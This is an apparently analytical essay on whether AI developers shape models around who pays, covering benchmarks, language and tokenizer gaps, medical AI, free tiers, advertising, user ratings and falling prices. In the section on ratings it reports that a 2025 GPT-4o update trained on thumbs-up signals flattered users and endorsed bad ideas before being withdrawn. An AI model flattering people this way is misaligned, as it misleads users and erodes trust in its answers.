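Usage figures show who reaches an AI system, but not how well it serves them. If developers follow revenue, their systems should be best at the kinds of work, the languages and the places with the most money behind them, and broadly they are. But rich countries also publish more text and keep better digital records, and either could produce the same pattern even if developers ignored revenue. The informative cases are therefore those where wealth doesn't coincide with plentiful text or good records, such as a rich country whose language has few speakers, or a poor country that governs itself in English.

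### What developers measure

Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so their tests are a clue to their aims. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that OpenAI built from paid professional work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and, within each sector, the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of these, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert or better on 47.6% of the tasks.

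GDPval selects occupations by total wages but gives each one the same number of tasks, so wages don't affect an occupation's weight in the headline score, which is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Total wages depend on how many people do a job as well as what it pays, so a large occupation with modest pay can be selected ahead of a small one with high pay. GDPval therefore favors high incomes less than a rule of gain times income would.

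SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, comes closer to counting dollars. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests, it consists of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, which paid over $1 million in total. A model's score is the amount it would have earned. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management ones, in which it had to pick the best proposal, and would have earned about $403,000. Newer models are far better. Because the score is in dollars, the largest job, which paid $32,000, counts as much as 320 jobs at $100 each, and a bug that bothers thousands of people doesn't count unless someone pays to have it fixed.

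Patwardhan and colleagues say their first version leaves out physical work and work that needs unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people. Because the selection rule is based on American economic output, it also excludes looking after your own children or parents, and work in other countries, such as at a clinic in Nigeria or on a farm in Ethiopia.

Wages also measure some benefits badly. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's value as the hours it takes multiplied by the typical hourly wage. This is a fair estimate of what a hospital saves when an AI does a doctor's paperwork, but in a village with no doctor, a correct diagnosis by an AI saves no wages, so this method gives it no value. According to the World Bank's latest World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), commercial applications in rich countries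 tend to replace expensive labor, whereas developing countries are more often short of skilled people and need quite different products.

Economists who add up the benefits of AI often use wages too. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) value the time that AI saves at each country's own wages and arrive at about $2.7 trillion a year. They say this is the cost of the labor saved, not a direct estimate of AI's effect on output. Treating it as a measure of human benefit would mean using Negishi's weights, since an hour saved in Uganda is valued only at what Ugandans earn.

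OpenAI also tests its models on academic science questions that no customer asks for, so its benchmarks based on paid work show one of its aims, not necessarily the main one. But GDPval states the rule explicitly, so readers don't have to infer the role of money from a correlation.

### Large poor languages and small rich ones

Languages are a better test because the number of speakers, their income and the amount of text vary widely from one language to the next. The World Bank notes that Hausa, Swahili and Zulu have far more speakers than Catalan, Finnish and Swedish but much less digitized text. Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria, and ChatGPT recognizes only 10–20% of sentences written in it, although that percentage may predate the newest models. In one comparison of models, accuracy in 16 African languages averaged about 45 percentage points below accuracy in English and French.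 According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, languages spoken mainly in poorer countries lack the substantial datasets that languages of high-income countries have.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well AI handles a language, and population is a similarly poor guide to how much AI knows about a country. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about 22 countries and the world at large, drawn from Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events. The models' accuracy on a country had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of its economy and only 0.15 with its population, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. These correlations cover only events before 2023, to be fair to models with older training data. On the full set of events, accuracy for 12 of the 22 countries was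 at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo.

A payment-weighted target would weight countries by total output, which is roughly the sum of their incomes. Almeida and colleagues therefore found roughly what we would expect if AI behavior followed spending. They attribute the result to training data, which explains it at least as well. A rich country has more journalists, more archives and more people writing about it online, so a model learns more about it even if no one at the AI company has a view on whether Congolese news matters. Language doesn't explain the result, because those questions were in English. Asking in the local language changed accuracy by less than three points in 10 of 16 countries, although accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New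 Guinea.

Other tests also suggest that data matters. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covers nearly 2,500 languages and finds that all three models tested are more accurate on languages with a larger digital presence. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to put made-up words into the right grammatical form. The amount of available data mattered most, though the models did better in Spanish than in English, which the paper attributes to Spanish's more regular grammar.

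If text is the immediate cause, money may still be behind it, through what people spent long ago on schools, newspapers and libraries. The descriptive claim, however, is about what AI developers' customers spend now. If every Hausa speaker got $20 a month to spend on AI services, developers would have a reason to pay for new Hausa data, but the money couldn't supply the decades of writing that Swedish already has.

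### Where money and text stop mattering

The clearest test is *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models played 14 dialogue games in 30 languages: the 24 official languages of the European Union plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In one game a model must describe a word without using certain other words, and in another it negotiates how to split a set of items. A program checks whether the players followed the rules and reached the goal, and gives a score out of 100. Each model played about 400 rounds in each language.

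Hakimov and colleagues also estimated the money behind each language. They took every country where the language is official, multiplied its output by the share of its people who speak the language, and added up the results. Seven of the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, are commercial products. Averaging the published scores within each set gives the following for seven of the languages:

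| Language | Two commercial models | Seven open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 88 | 54 |
| Swedish | 84 | 52 |
| Spanish | 78 | 48 |
| Arabic | 74 | 42 |
| Estonian | 87 | 42 |
| Maltese | 84 | 33 |
| Irish | 81 | 26 |

Roughly as the money theory predicts, all seven open-weight models tend to score higher in languages with more money behind them. The rank correlations range from 0.22 to 0.78, but only the two strongest are statistically significant. Scores also correlate with the amount of text on the web in each language (0.72). Languages with more money tend to have more text, so these figures can't show which matters more.

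The commercial models' performance follows neither money nor text. Its correlations with money are −0.13 and −0.02, and with text 0.03 and 0.06. Both commercial models play better in Maltese, which has around half a million speakers, than in Spanish, which has hundreds of millions. Both sets of models do worse in Arabic than in Swedish, although Arabic has more than 400 million speakers and the Arab countries' combined output is several times Sweden's. The translation of the games may be partly to blame, because native speakers checked only six of the languages, not including Arabic. Hakimov and colleagues also ran each language only once, so small differences mean little.

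The paper concludes that equal treatment of languages is possible but depends on effort that the market doesn't reward. Its own results are hard to reconcile with the claim about the market. The models that treat small languages most evenly come from two companies with strong reasons to care about revenue, while the models that treat them less evenly are free to download.

One possible explanation is that general ability carries over between languages, so a developer who builds a very good model for English speakers gets decent Maltese at little extra cost. Most of the open-weight models are probably smaller, but size alone doesn't determine performance, since Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, did worse than much smaller rivals. Another possibility is that demand for Maltese comes from outside Malta. A bank or software company that operates across Europe wants one system that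 works in every country, and it may have a large budget.

EU law is a weaker explanation for the commercial models' scores in the EU's 24 official languages. The EU's charter of rights entitles people to write to EU institutions in any of these languages and get an answer in the same one, so a public body that relies on AI has a reason to want all 24. But Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian are not official EU languages, and the commercial models average between 83 and 88 in them, about the same as in the official ones.

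Hakimov and colleagues show that a language can do well with little money and little text directly behind it, but not that languages whose speakers are poor usually do. Their 30 languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, so the results don't establish that Hausa now works as well as Maltese. Malta also belongs to a rich trading bloc, and many of its people speak English.

### What a request costs

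A model can work well in a language and still be expensive to use in it. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from a large body of writing. Common English words tend to be a single token, while a word in a language with less text may break into three or more.

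In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared 20 African languages with English on 11 tokenizers, mostly using professional translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the typical African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara, a West African language, needed 8.9 times as many when written in the N'Ko script. Tokens per word can overstate the cost in languages like Zulu, which use fewer words because each long word can carry more meaning.

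Hakimov and colleagues calculated the actual bills for their games and found smaller differences. The median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower, so the score per dollar was roughly 30% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and achieved 58% of the English score, so the score per dollar was only about a quarter of that for English.

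Most people who chat with an AI are never billed for tokens, but the company that wants to build the farming advice in feature B would be. Somide uses a text-message service for farmers as one of three worked examples. If a request costs 7.4 times as much in Amharic as in English, the Amharic request takes 740 times as large a share of a $600 income as the English request takes of a $60,000 income.

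Some languages need more tokens than others because of the text the tokenizer learned from. This doesn't seem to be a pricing decision, since the price per token is the same for everyone. Commercial developers seem to have done more to reduce the gap than the makers of free, open-weight models. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports that Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many with the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Bengali has a very large number of speakers, most of them poor, so this improvement fits either a wish to serve more people or a hope of future sales.

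### English, use and feedback

Having English as its main official language can help a poor country get better answers from AI models, regardless of what its people spend. For its World Development Report, the World Bank tested four leading models on questions about 20 public services, such as how to renew an identity card, in each of 166 countries. Countries whose main official language is English scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than others, after the analysts allowed for income per person and how ready the government was to offer services online. Most countries scored somewhere between 6 and 10, so the advantage is modest. The analysts suspect that the mix of languages in the training data explains it. A country's score on the United Nations' index of digital government also strongly predicted its score on the test, which suggests that models answer well where officials have put the answers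 online.

English may also affect who benefits next. Fan and Nguyen used records of conversations with Claude to measure how far AI use in each country leans toward the best-paid occupations. On their index, 0 means no lean and a value near 1 means that nearly all use is in those occupations. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Richer countries have lower scores, as the money theory would suggest. But having English as an official language is what predicts a falling score, which means that use is spreading to lower-paid work. Claude has been especially popular with programmers, so these records may exaggerate the lean.

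People who find that a chatbot is bad at their language may switch to English or give up, so developers see little sign of demand for that language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares how often people used each language with how well models score in it on a standard knowledge test. People generally used languages that scored below about 65, including major ones like Arabic, less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use rose with the score. African languages were almost absent from the logs. A developer who relied on these logs could easily conclude that few people want a Hausa chatbot, when more people might use one that worked better.

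Improving a model's command of a language can also increase its use. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that South Korea, Thailand and Japan had the largest changes in AI use in the first quarter of 2026, and partly credits models' better command of Asian languages. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Microsoft sells AI and is reporting a trend, not an experiment. If the report is right, a developer has to improve the model before the new users arrive, and one that cares about revenue will start where those users can pay. Japan's population is only about a third larger than the number of Hausa speakers in Nigeria, but its economy is more than ten times the size of Nigeria's.

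### Medical AI in unfamiliar places

Even when a model can process a person's language, it may work poorly for them because its training data came from different people or conditions. Researchers affiliated with Oxford University trained a model on records from British emergency departments to sort patients with suspected COVID-19. The World Bank reports that its performance fell sharply on data from two hospitals in Vietnam because the patients and their diseases were different. In Thailand, a Google tool that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures because the clinics' lighting didn't match that in its training images.

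The World Bank also describes a study in Nigeria in which health workers used a language model to check their decisions. The model didn't reliably catch missed diagnoses, a major cause of poor care. The workers found its feedback helpful but weren't good at telling its sound advice from the bad. The World Bank suggests that the model fell short because it lacked local and seasonal information, such as which illnesses were going around, and because it saw only what the health worker had written down. The lack of local information fits an explanation based on rich countries' data, but a model from anywhere would do badly with notes that left out the key symptom.

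In a clinical trial in Kenya, a similar system improved record-keeping and helped staff follow guidelines on drugs and doses, but patients' health didn't improve significantly. Developers' priorities may be partly to blame for results like these, but a lack of funding isn't the whole problem, because philanthropists are putting a lot of money into medical AI for poor countries.

These tools are more common than research on whether they work. The World Bank cites a review that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real staff and patients in places with few resources, and only 17 of those measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. By contrast, OpenAI has a test designed specifically to measure whether its models can do the work of well-paid Americans.

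### Written rules for people who aren't customers

The best evidence that AI behavior doesn't only follow money may be what developers tell their models to do. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both rank instructions by the role of whoever gives them, not by how much that person pays. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 uses a similar order but applies it less strictly. Someone on a free plan therefore has the same standing in a conversation as someone who pays $200 a month. But the business, which is usually the one paying the developer, can restrict what the model does for its users.

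People who are neither businesses nor users can't give the model instructions, but they get some consideration. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should care about the people its actions affect as well as the people it talks to, and the Model Spec limits help that would harm others. If an employer asks for a way to reject job applicants illegally, the applicants' interests count against the request even though they have paid nothing. A target weighted by payment would not take those interests into account.

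These rules mostly apply once a conversation has begun. They can stop a model from helping to cheat a Hausa speaker, but they don't determine whether anyone trains it to speak Hausa. Neither company ignores money, either. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude is central to the company's commercial success, which the company considers central to its mission. The rules are also statements of intent, and a company can revise them without asking the people they protect.

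### How strong is the causal case?

Proving that spending drives AI behavior would require changing what a group can spend, keeping its language and supply of text the same, and seeing whether developers respond. Economists have found roughly this kind of evidence in drug research, but nobody seems to have it for AI. The case is strongest for the choice of what to build and test, where developers sometimes say themselves that they follow spending. It is much weaker for how well a finished model treats different people. The amount of text in a group's language accounts for most of money's effect on that treatment. In the leading commercial models, the treatment is less closely tied to either money or text.

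A strict dollar vote would rank languages differently from the order in which developers have served them. If Nigeria's 94 million Hausa speakers had an average income of $600, their combined income would be $56 billion, more than twice Malta's output. They could spend only a small part of that on software, but a simple count of gain times income would still put Hausa ahead of Maltese. Hausa speakers seem to be getting less than even their small incomes would justify. Better data and easier ways to pay could close that part of the gap, even if developers kept following spending.

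## Do free services, advertising and falling prices give non-payers a say?

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so a lack of money doesn't shut them out altogether. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) that, according to figures OpenAI gave reporters on December 2, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million subscribers pay for it. Roughly eleven users in twelve therefore pay nothing. A chatbot can survive this way if an extra answer costs little and somebody else's money covers it.

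The share of ChatGPT users who pay has grown quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025) put it at about 5% in July 2025 and relayed a company projection of 8.5% by 2030. The new figures work out to about 8.3%, but Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) notes that they include business plans, which OpenAI's earlier counts left out.

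Household payments in the United States are rarer still. An NPR story published by Michigan Public, *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), reports that about 3% of households were paying for AI in February. The figure comes from *Not quite mAInstream* by Bowley and Wadford (2026), who counted payments by Bank of America customers and found that households earning over $125,000 were among the largest groups of payers. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives 2%, based on PNC Bank's data. Surveys give higher figures. Parks Associates' *AI Is Moving Beyond Free* reports that 22% of consumers in American homes with internet use a paid AI tool, though some of them may get it from an employer. Bank records may also miss people who subscribe through a phone's app store. By any of these counts, far fewer people pay for AI than use it. USAFacts' *How many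 Americans are using AI* reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% of Americans had used AI tools.

### What a free user gets

In June 2026, a free user could send ChatGPT's default model 10 messages every five hours before dropping to a weaker one, according to Michigan Public. A free user active around the clock could therefore send it about 50 messages a day, while a subscriber on the $20 Plus plan could send up to 1,280.

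Some products have no free version. OpenAI sells "dots", AI assistants that take on continuing tasks and look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists dots for Plus and more expensive plans, but not for the free plan or the cheap plan, Go. In one of the company's examples, a dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Households that struggle to pay the bill would gain most from this, but they are also the least likely to have $20 a month for the subscription.

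Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told NPR that OpenAI will probably always offer a free version of it and that subscribers will always be a minority. He wouldn't promise a free version of its successor, an assistant that acts on its own and may cost too much to give away. The company decides what free access includes, and people who don't pay have no subscription to cancel if it takes something away. Whether they can influence the company in another way depends on what they provide instead of money.

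### Advertising

Free users can provide attention, which OpenAI began selling to advertisers in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were available in over 40 countries and were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

An advertiser that wants a sale should bid no more for a click than its profit on the sale times the chance that the click leads to one. Suppose a shop makes $50 on each phone it sells, and two people ask ChatGPT why their phone battery dies so fast. If one click in 50 from people like the first person ends in a sale, the shop can bid up to $1. If the second person lives on $600 a year, and one click in 5,000 from people like them ends in a sale, the shop can bid up to one cent. For someone who can't buy anything, the right bid is zero, as it was for the destitute people who wanted feature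 C.

According to OpenAI, advertisers can target by location, and in most campaigns they now pay by the click or use bidding that aims at outcomes such as purchases. A system that aims at purchases will tend to favor people who buy, even if the advertiser doesn't know anyone's income. A charity or a health ministry might pay to reach poor people because they are poor, but most advertisers want customers.

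Older advertising businesses give an idea of how unequal the resulting weights can be. The table shows average revenue per user for one quarter. Facebook's figures come from GlobalData's *Facebook’s Average Revenue per User by Geography*, and Pinterest's come from PPC Land's *Pinterest reaches 600 million users while revenue climbs 17% in third quarter*.

| Region | Facebook, first quarter of 2022 | Pinterest, third quarter of 2025 |
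| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Canada | $48.29 | $7.64 |
| Europe | $15.35 | $1.31 |
| Asia-Pacific | $4.47 | (in rest of world) |
| Rest of world | $3.14 | $0.21 |

Facebook earned about 15 times as much per user in North America as in its "rest of world" group, and Pinterest earned about 36 times as much. (Facebook's figures are old because its owner, Meta, switched to measures that cover all its apps together.) Revenue per user depends on income, but also on how long people spend in the app and how many ads they see. A regional average also combines people with very different incomes, such as a banker in São Paulo and a farm laborer. The gap can shrink. Pinterest's ratio fell from about 50 to about 36 in a year, as its revenue per user grew 44% in the rest of the world and 5% in North America.

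These weights affect which users a company is pleased to have. Pinterest gained 21 million users in the third quarter of 2026, 17 million of them outside the United States and Europe. Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*, still called the recovery in Europe a major positive, because Pinterest earns much more per user there and in the United States. At the previous year's revenue per user, the 17 million would bring in about $3.6 million a quarter, the same as 470,000 North American users.

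ChatGPT's ads so far bring in about a dollar per user per year (a billion dollars spread over a billion weekly users), compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. Many users don't see ads, so the figure for those who do is higher, but it would have to rise enormously before ad viewers mattered as much to revenue as subscribers do.

OpenAI's rules limit what advertisers get for their money. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, that it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, and that advertisers can't see conversations. Only adults on the Free and Go plans see ads. Free users can opt out, but they then get fewer daily messages, so someone with no money has to give up some access to avoid ads.

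If OpenAI keeps the promise about answers, a viewer's spending power has no effect on the reply to a particular question. One subscriber interviewed by Michigan Public doubts that OpenAI will keep it, and researches products on a paid search engine without ads. Even if kept, the promise doesn't cover which languages OpenAI improves next or which countries get a new feature first, and ad revenue gives the company a reason to prefer places where advertisers pay more per click.

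During the test, OpenAI also kept ads away from topics such as health, mental health and politics. This sensibly prevents clinics from bidding for the attention of frightened parents, but it also means that a question about a sick baby brings in no advertising money, whoever asks it. Much of the help poor users might need most from a chatbot falls under these topics, so OpenAI needs a reason other than advertising revenue to care about providing it.

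Advertising pays for the global poor's access and gives them a little influence, in proportion to what they might buy. It helps people without bank accounts more than a cheap subscription does, because watching an ad doesn't require a card, but a shop that sells only online will bid little for a customer who can't pay online. People who are offline get nothing from advertising. OpenAI doesn't show ads to anyone who says they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, so children bring in no ad revenue even when they use ChatGPT every day. People who haven't been born yet bring in none either, because they can't buy anything. Advertising gives no weight to any of these people's welfare for its own sake, because advertisers bid according to what a viewer might buy.

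Advertising may also be a poor way to pay for the next generation of products. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Michigan Public, points out that a good assistant works in the background, so its user looks at a screen less and sees fewer ads. If he's right, the free plan could fall further behind the paid ones just as AI becomes more useful.

### Ratings and conversations

Free users also provide information. They can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers to choose between. A developer can train on this feedback much as it trains on comparisons from hired labelers. It can also train on the conversations themselves, or study them to find where the model fails.

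This channel reverses the usual order of influence. Under OpenAI's data policies, the company may train on chats from its consumer plans, free or paid, unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on the chats of business customers. A student on the free plan may therefore contribute more to the training data than a bank with 10,000 paid accounts. (The bank can of course complain to its sales representative.)

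OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is good evidence that user ratings can change a model. In April 2025, the company made several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The new version flattered people and went along with bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. People who had never paid OpenAI had probably helped change how the model treated hundreds of millions of others. OpenAI was right to overrule their ratings, but the episode also suggests that free users have as much influence as the developer chooses to give them.

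The share of feedback that comes from free users depends on how often they rate answers compared with paying users. If everyone rated answers equally often, free users would supply eleven-twelfths of the ratings. If each paying user rated ten times as many answers as each free user, which is possible given the message limits, payers would supply nearly half. Even then, ratings would reflect the number of users much more closely than spending does. A free user's rating counts the same whether they live on $600 a year or $60,000.

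Defenders of payment weighting can't really count the influence of free users' ratings in its favor. A developer that strictly followed spending would weight each rating by what the person might one day pay. OpenAI doesn't mention doing this in its account of the GPT-4o episode, so to the extent that free users' ratings shape ChatGPT, the company is departing from payment weighting. One could reply that it is still following money indirectly, because happy free users become subscribers. That may explain why it listens to a student in Ohio, but it is a weaker explanation for listening to someone who is unlikely ever to have $20 a month to spare.

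The people missing from the data are largely those who are left out elsewhere too. People who are offline don't click, and neither do people who have given up on a chatbot that is bad at their language. OpenAI's terms bar children under 13, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can switch off training on the teenager's chats, so a parent can take away the only say the teenager had. Ratings also leave out people not yet born and people who live with an AI system's decisions without using it, such as the Kenyan families with health bills they couldn't pay.

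Feedback is also weak evidence of what is good for the person who gives it. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, and the flattering answers of April 2025 were popular in this sense. A poor user who gets confident but wrong farming advice may rate it highly in March and discover the mistake in August. The rating gives that user influence, but considering the user's interests would require someone at the company to check whether the advice worked.

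### Falling prices

Price cuts might eventually make the problem of payment much smaller without anyone changing the weights. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of matching the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

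At 7 cents per million tokens, a thousand-word answer in English costs about a hundredth of a cent. Some tokenizers need around seven times as many tokens for Amharic, but the same answer would still cost less than a tenth of a cent. The mobile data needed to send the question can easily cost more than the answer.

The best models have not become cheap in the same way. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in 2023 and still did in June 2026, although subscribers now get far more for that price. People who can't afford the newest model get something like it later. A two-year-old model that works is nearly as good as a new one for advice on treating a crop disease, but it may be useless for winning freelance programming jobs against people who have the new one.

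Lower costs help the farmers from the earlier example even though their weight stays the same. The developer in that example could build only one feature, so the email users, who bid $60,000, beat the farmers, who bid $54,000. Suppose instead that the developer can build every feature whose bids cover its cost. If each feature costs $70,000 to build and run, the developer builds neither. If the cost falls to $50,000, the developer builds both, and the farmers no longer have to outbid anyone. The people who wanted help with emergency aid still bid nothing, but if their feature cost only a few dollars, one person who cared about it could pay for it.

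Cheaper computing helps with separate products, but it does much less to change a default behavior that everyone shares, such as how readily a model refuses medical questions.

Companies have also begun to charge less in poorer countries. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and later sold it in the United States for $8. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that the company expected the cheaper plan, which carries ads, to attract new users. A year of Go at the Indian price is about 9% of a $600 annual income, so it is aimed at India's middle class, not its farm laborers. But for someone who can afford it, the plan turns a wish into effective demand, which makes this the simplest kind of gap to correct.

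Open-weight models go further, because their users needn't pay the developer at all. Some are small enough to run on a phone. One version of Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, needs only about two gigabytes of memory and works offline once downloaded. The 530 million adults who own a smartphone but have no financial account wouldn't need a way to pay for such a model. People who live outside mobile coverage could also use it, if somebody loaded it onto their phones.

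A person who uses an open-weight model offline normally sends the developer neither money nor ratings. They have access to the model but lack even the little influence that a free ChatGPT user has, because the developer can't know they exist. Open weights do offer another kind of influence, since a university in Kano could retrain the model to handle Hausa better without asking anyone's permission. That requires skills and computers, and the university would make the choices. Such retraining is badly needed because open-weight models handle small languages unevenly.

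People not yet born should gain more from falling prices than anyone alive, because they will presumably be able to use today's best systems for almost nothing. But that future access gives them no influence over how developers build AI now, and it would do little to compensate them if developers' decisions turn out badly for them.

### A cheap tutor in Ghana

A cheap system can already do a lot for children who are poor now. Rising Academies, a network of schools in West Africa, built Rori, a mathematics tutor that students talk to through WhatsApp. It runs on basic phones over slow connections and can cost as little as $5 per student.

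*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports the first year of a trial with about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools in Ghana. The researchers assigned some schools to use the tutor Rori and others to go without it. All the students kept their ordinary mathematics lessons, and those in the Rori schools also had two half-hour sessions a week with the tutor for eight months. Their scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the other group's, enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile.

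That is a large effect for the money, but the design leaves some doubt about its cause. The Rori group spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the added time. A paper workbook might have produced part of the gain. Eleven schools is also a small number when whole schools are assigned, because one excellent head teacher can shift the results of a hundred students.

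Five dollars is about 1% of a year's income for someone at the extreme poverty line. Some very poor parents could pay that, but almost none could pay for ChatGPT Plus. A price drop this large can let a family become a paying customer even if its income stays the same.

The students got access to Rori and a good deal of consideration, but hardly any influence. They didn't choose it over a rival, and the lessons suited them because a school network had set out to teach children like them. The adults who considered their needs had already decided that teaching these children mathematics was worth paying for.

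## Can donors and governments buy on behalf of the poor?

If AI developers follow spending, a donor or government can try to make AI serve poor people by spending on their behalf. Medicine best shows how well this works. For decades, drug companies largely ignored the diseases of people who couldn't pay. Donors and governments then spent money on those diseases, and researchers have measured some of the results.

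### Drug research follows the market

In the working-paper version of *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004), a 1% larger potential market for a category of drugs led to 4–6% more new drugs in it. That figure includes generics, which are copies of existing drugs, but the published version also reports a large effect on drugs with new active ingredients. The paper uses changes in the ages of Americans because a correlation between spending and research wouldn't prove much, since a promising discovery can increase both. When a large generation reaches middle age, the market for the drugs that middle-aged people take grows without drug companies causing it.

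Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response, estimating that a 1% larger market brings about 0.25% more new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. If these percentages held for changes of any size, a donor who wanted to double the number of new drugs for a disease would need to make the market 19% larger at the low end of Acemoglu and Linn's range, but about 16 times as large on the later estimate. Dubois and colleagues' measure of market size also includes what insurers and governments would spend on patients' behalf, and counts it the same as patients' own spending.

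Three counts show what companies developed for people who had little money and, at first, few donors or governments buying for them. *Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, 2002) covered 1975–99. *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)* (Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues, 2013) used a wider list of 49 diseases. *Neglected Diseases Continue to Require Attention Despite Progress* (Pharmaceutical Processing World, 2019) reports a later count by two researchers at the University of São Paulo.

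| Period | Type of product | Total | For neglected diseases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975–99 | New chemical entities | 1,393 | 16 (1.1%) |
| 2000–11 | New chemical entities | 336 | 4 (1.2%) |
| 2000–11 | All new drugs and vaccines | 850 | 37 (4.4%) |
| 2012 to September 2018 | New drugs | 256 | 8 (3.1%) |

The earlier figure of 1.1% covers only new chemical entities, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.4%. Among new chemical entities alone, the share barely changed.

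Neglected diseases caused 11% of the world's disease burden in 2004, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Cancer caused 5% and got 81 new chemical entities, about 40 times as many per DALY as neglected diseases. Diarrhea explains some of this difference, because it accounted for nearly half of the neglected burden, and clean water and rehydration salts can prevent many of those deaths without any new drug. But the new drugs for neglected diseases were unusually useful. The World Health Organization put 14 of these 29 drugs on its list of essential medicines, against 26 of 727 for all other diseases.

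Rare diseases show that a small number of patients doesn't deter companies if somebody can pay. According to *Profits First, Health Second*, drug companies spent about $100 on research per person with a rare disease in 2021, and 58 cents per person with a neglected tropical disease. (The 58 cents is probably too high, because the spending covers some diseases that the number of patients leaves out.)

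More recent counts are hard to compare with these. Policy Cures Research's *Infectious Disease R&D Tracker* lists 979 approved products for neglected diseases since 1999, but 812 are diagnostic tests. A narrower Policy Cures Research list, which still includes tests, has 183 products from 1999 to 2023. Regulators or the WHO approved 64% of those in the last ten years. Progress has probably sped up, but not because the diseases became profitable. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* concludes that new medicines for these diseases still depend on nonprofit partnerships, universities and similar funders.

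### A drug and a harvest that went elsewhere

A company can also stop making a drug that already works. Sleeping sickness is a parasitic disease in Africa that normally kills people who don't get treatment. In 1990, American regulators approved eflornithine for the late stage of the disease. It was less toxic than the older drug, melarsoprol, and so effective that people called it the "resurrection drug". But it was too expensive for the countries that needed it, as NPS MedicineWise's *eflornithine hydrochloride* explains. Its maker stopped production in 1995 because the drug wasn't making a profit, according to a press release from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. (*The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* gives the year as 1999.) The charity and the WHO looked for another manufacturer but found none.

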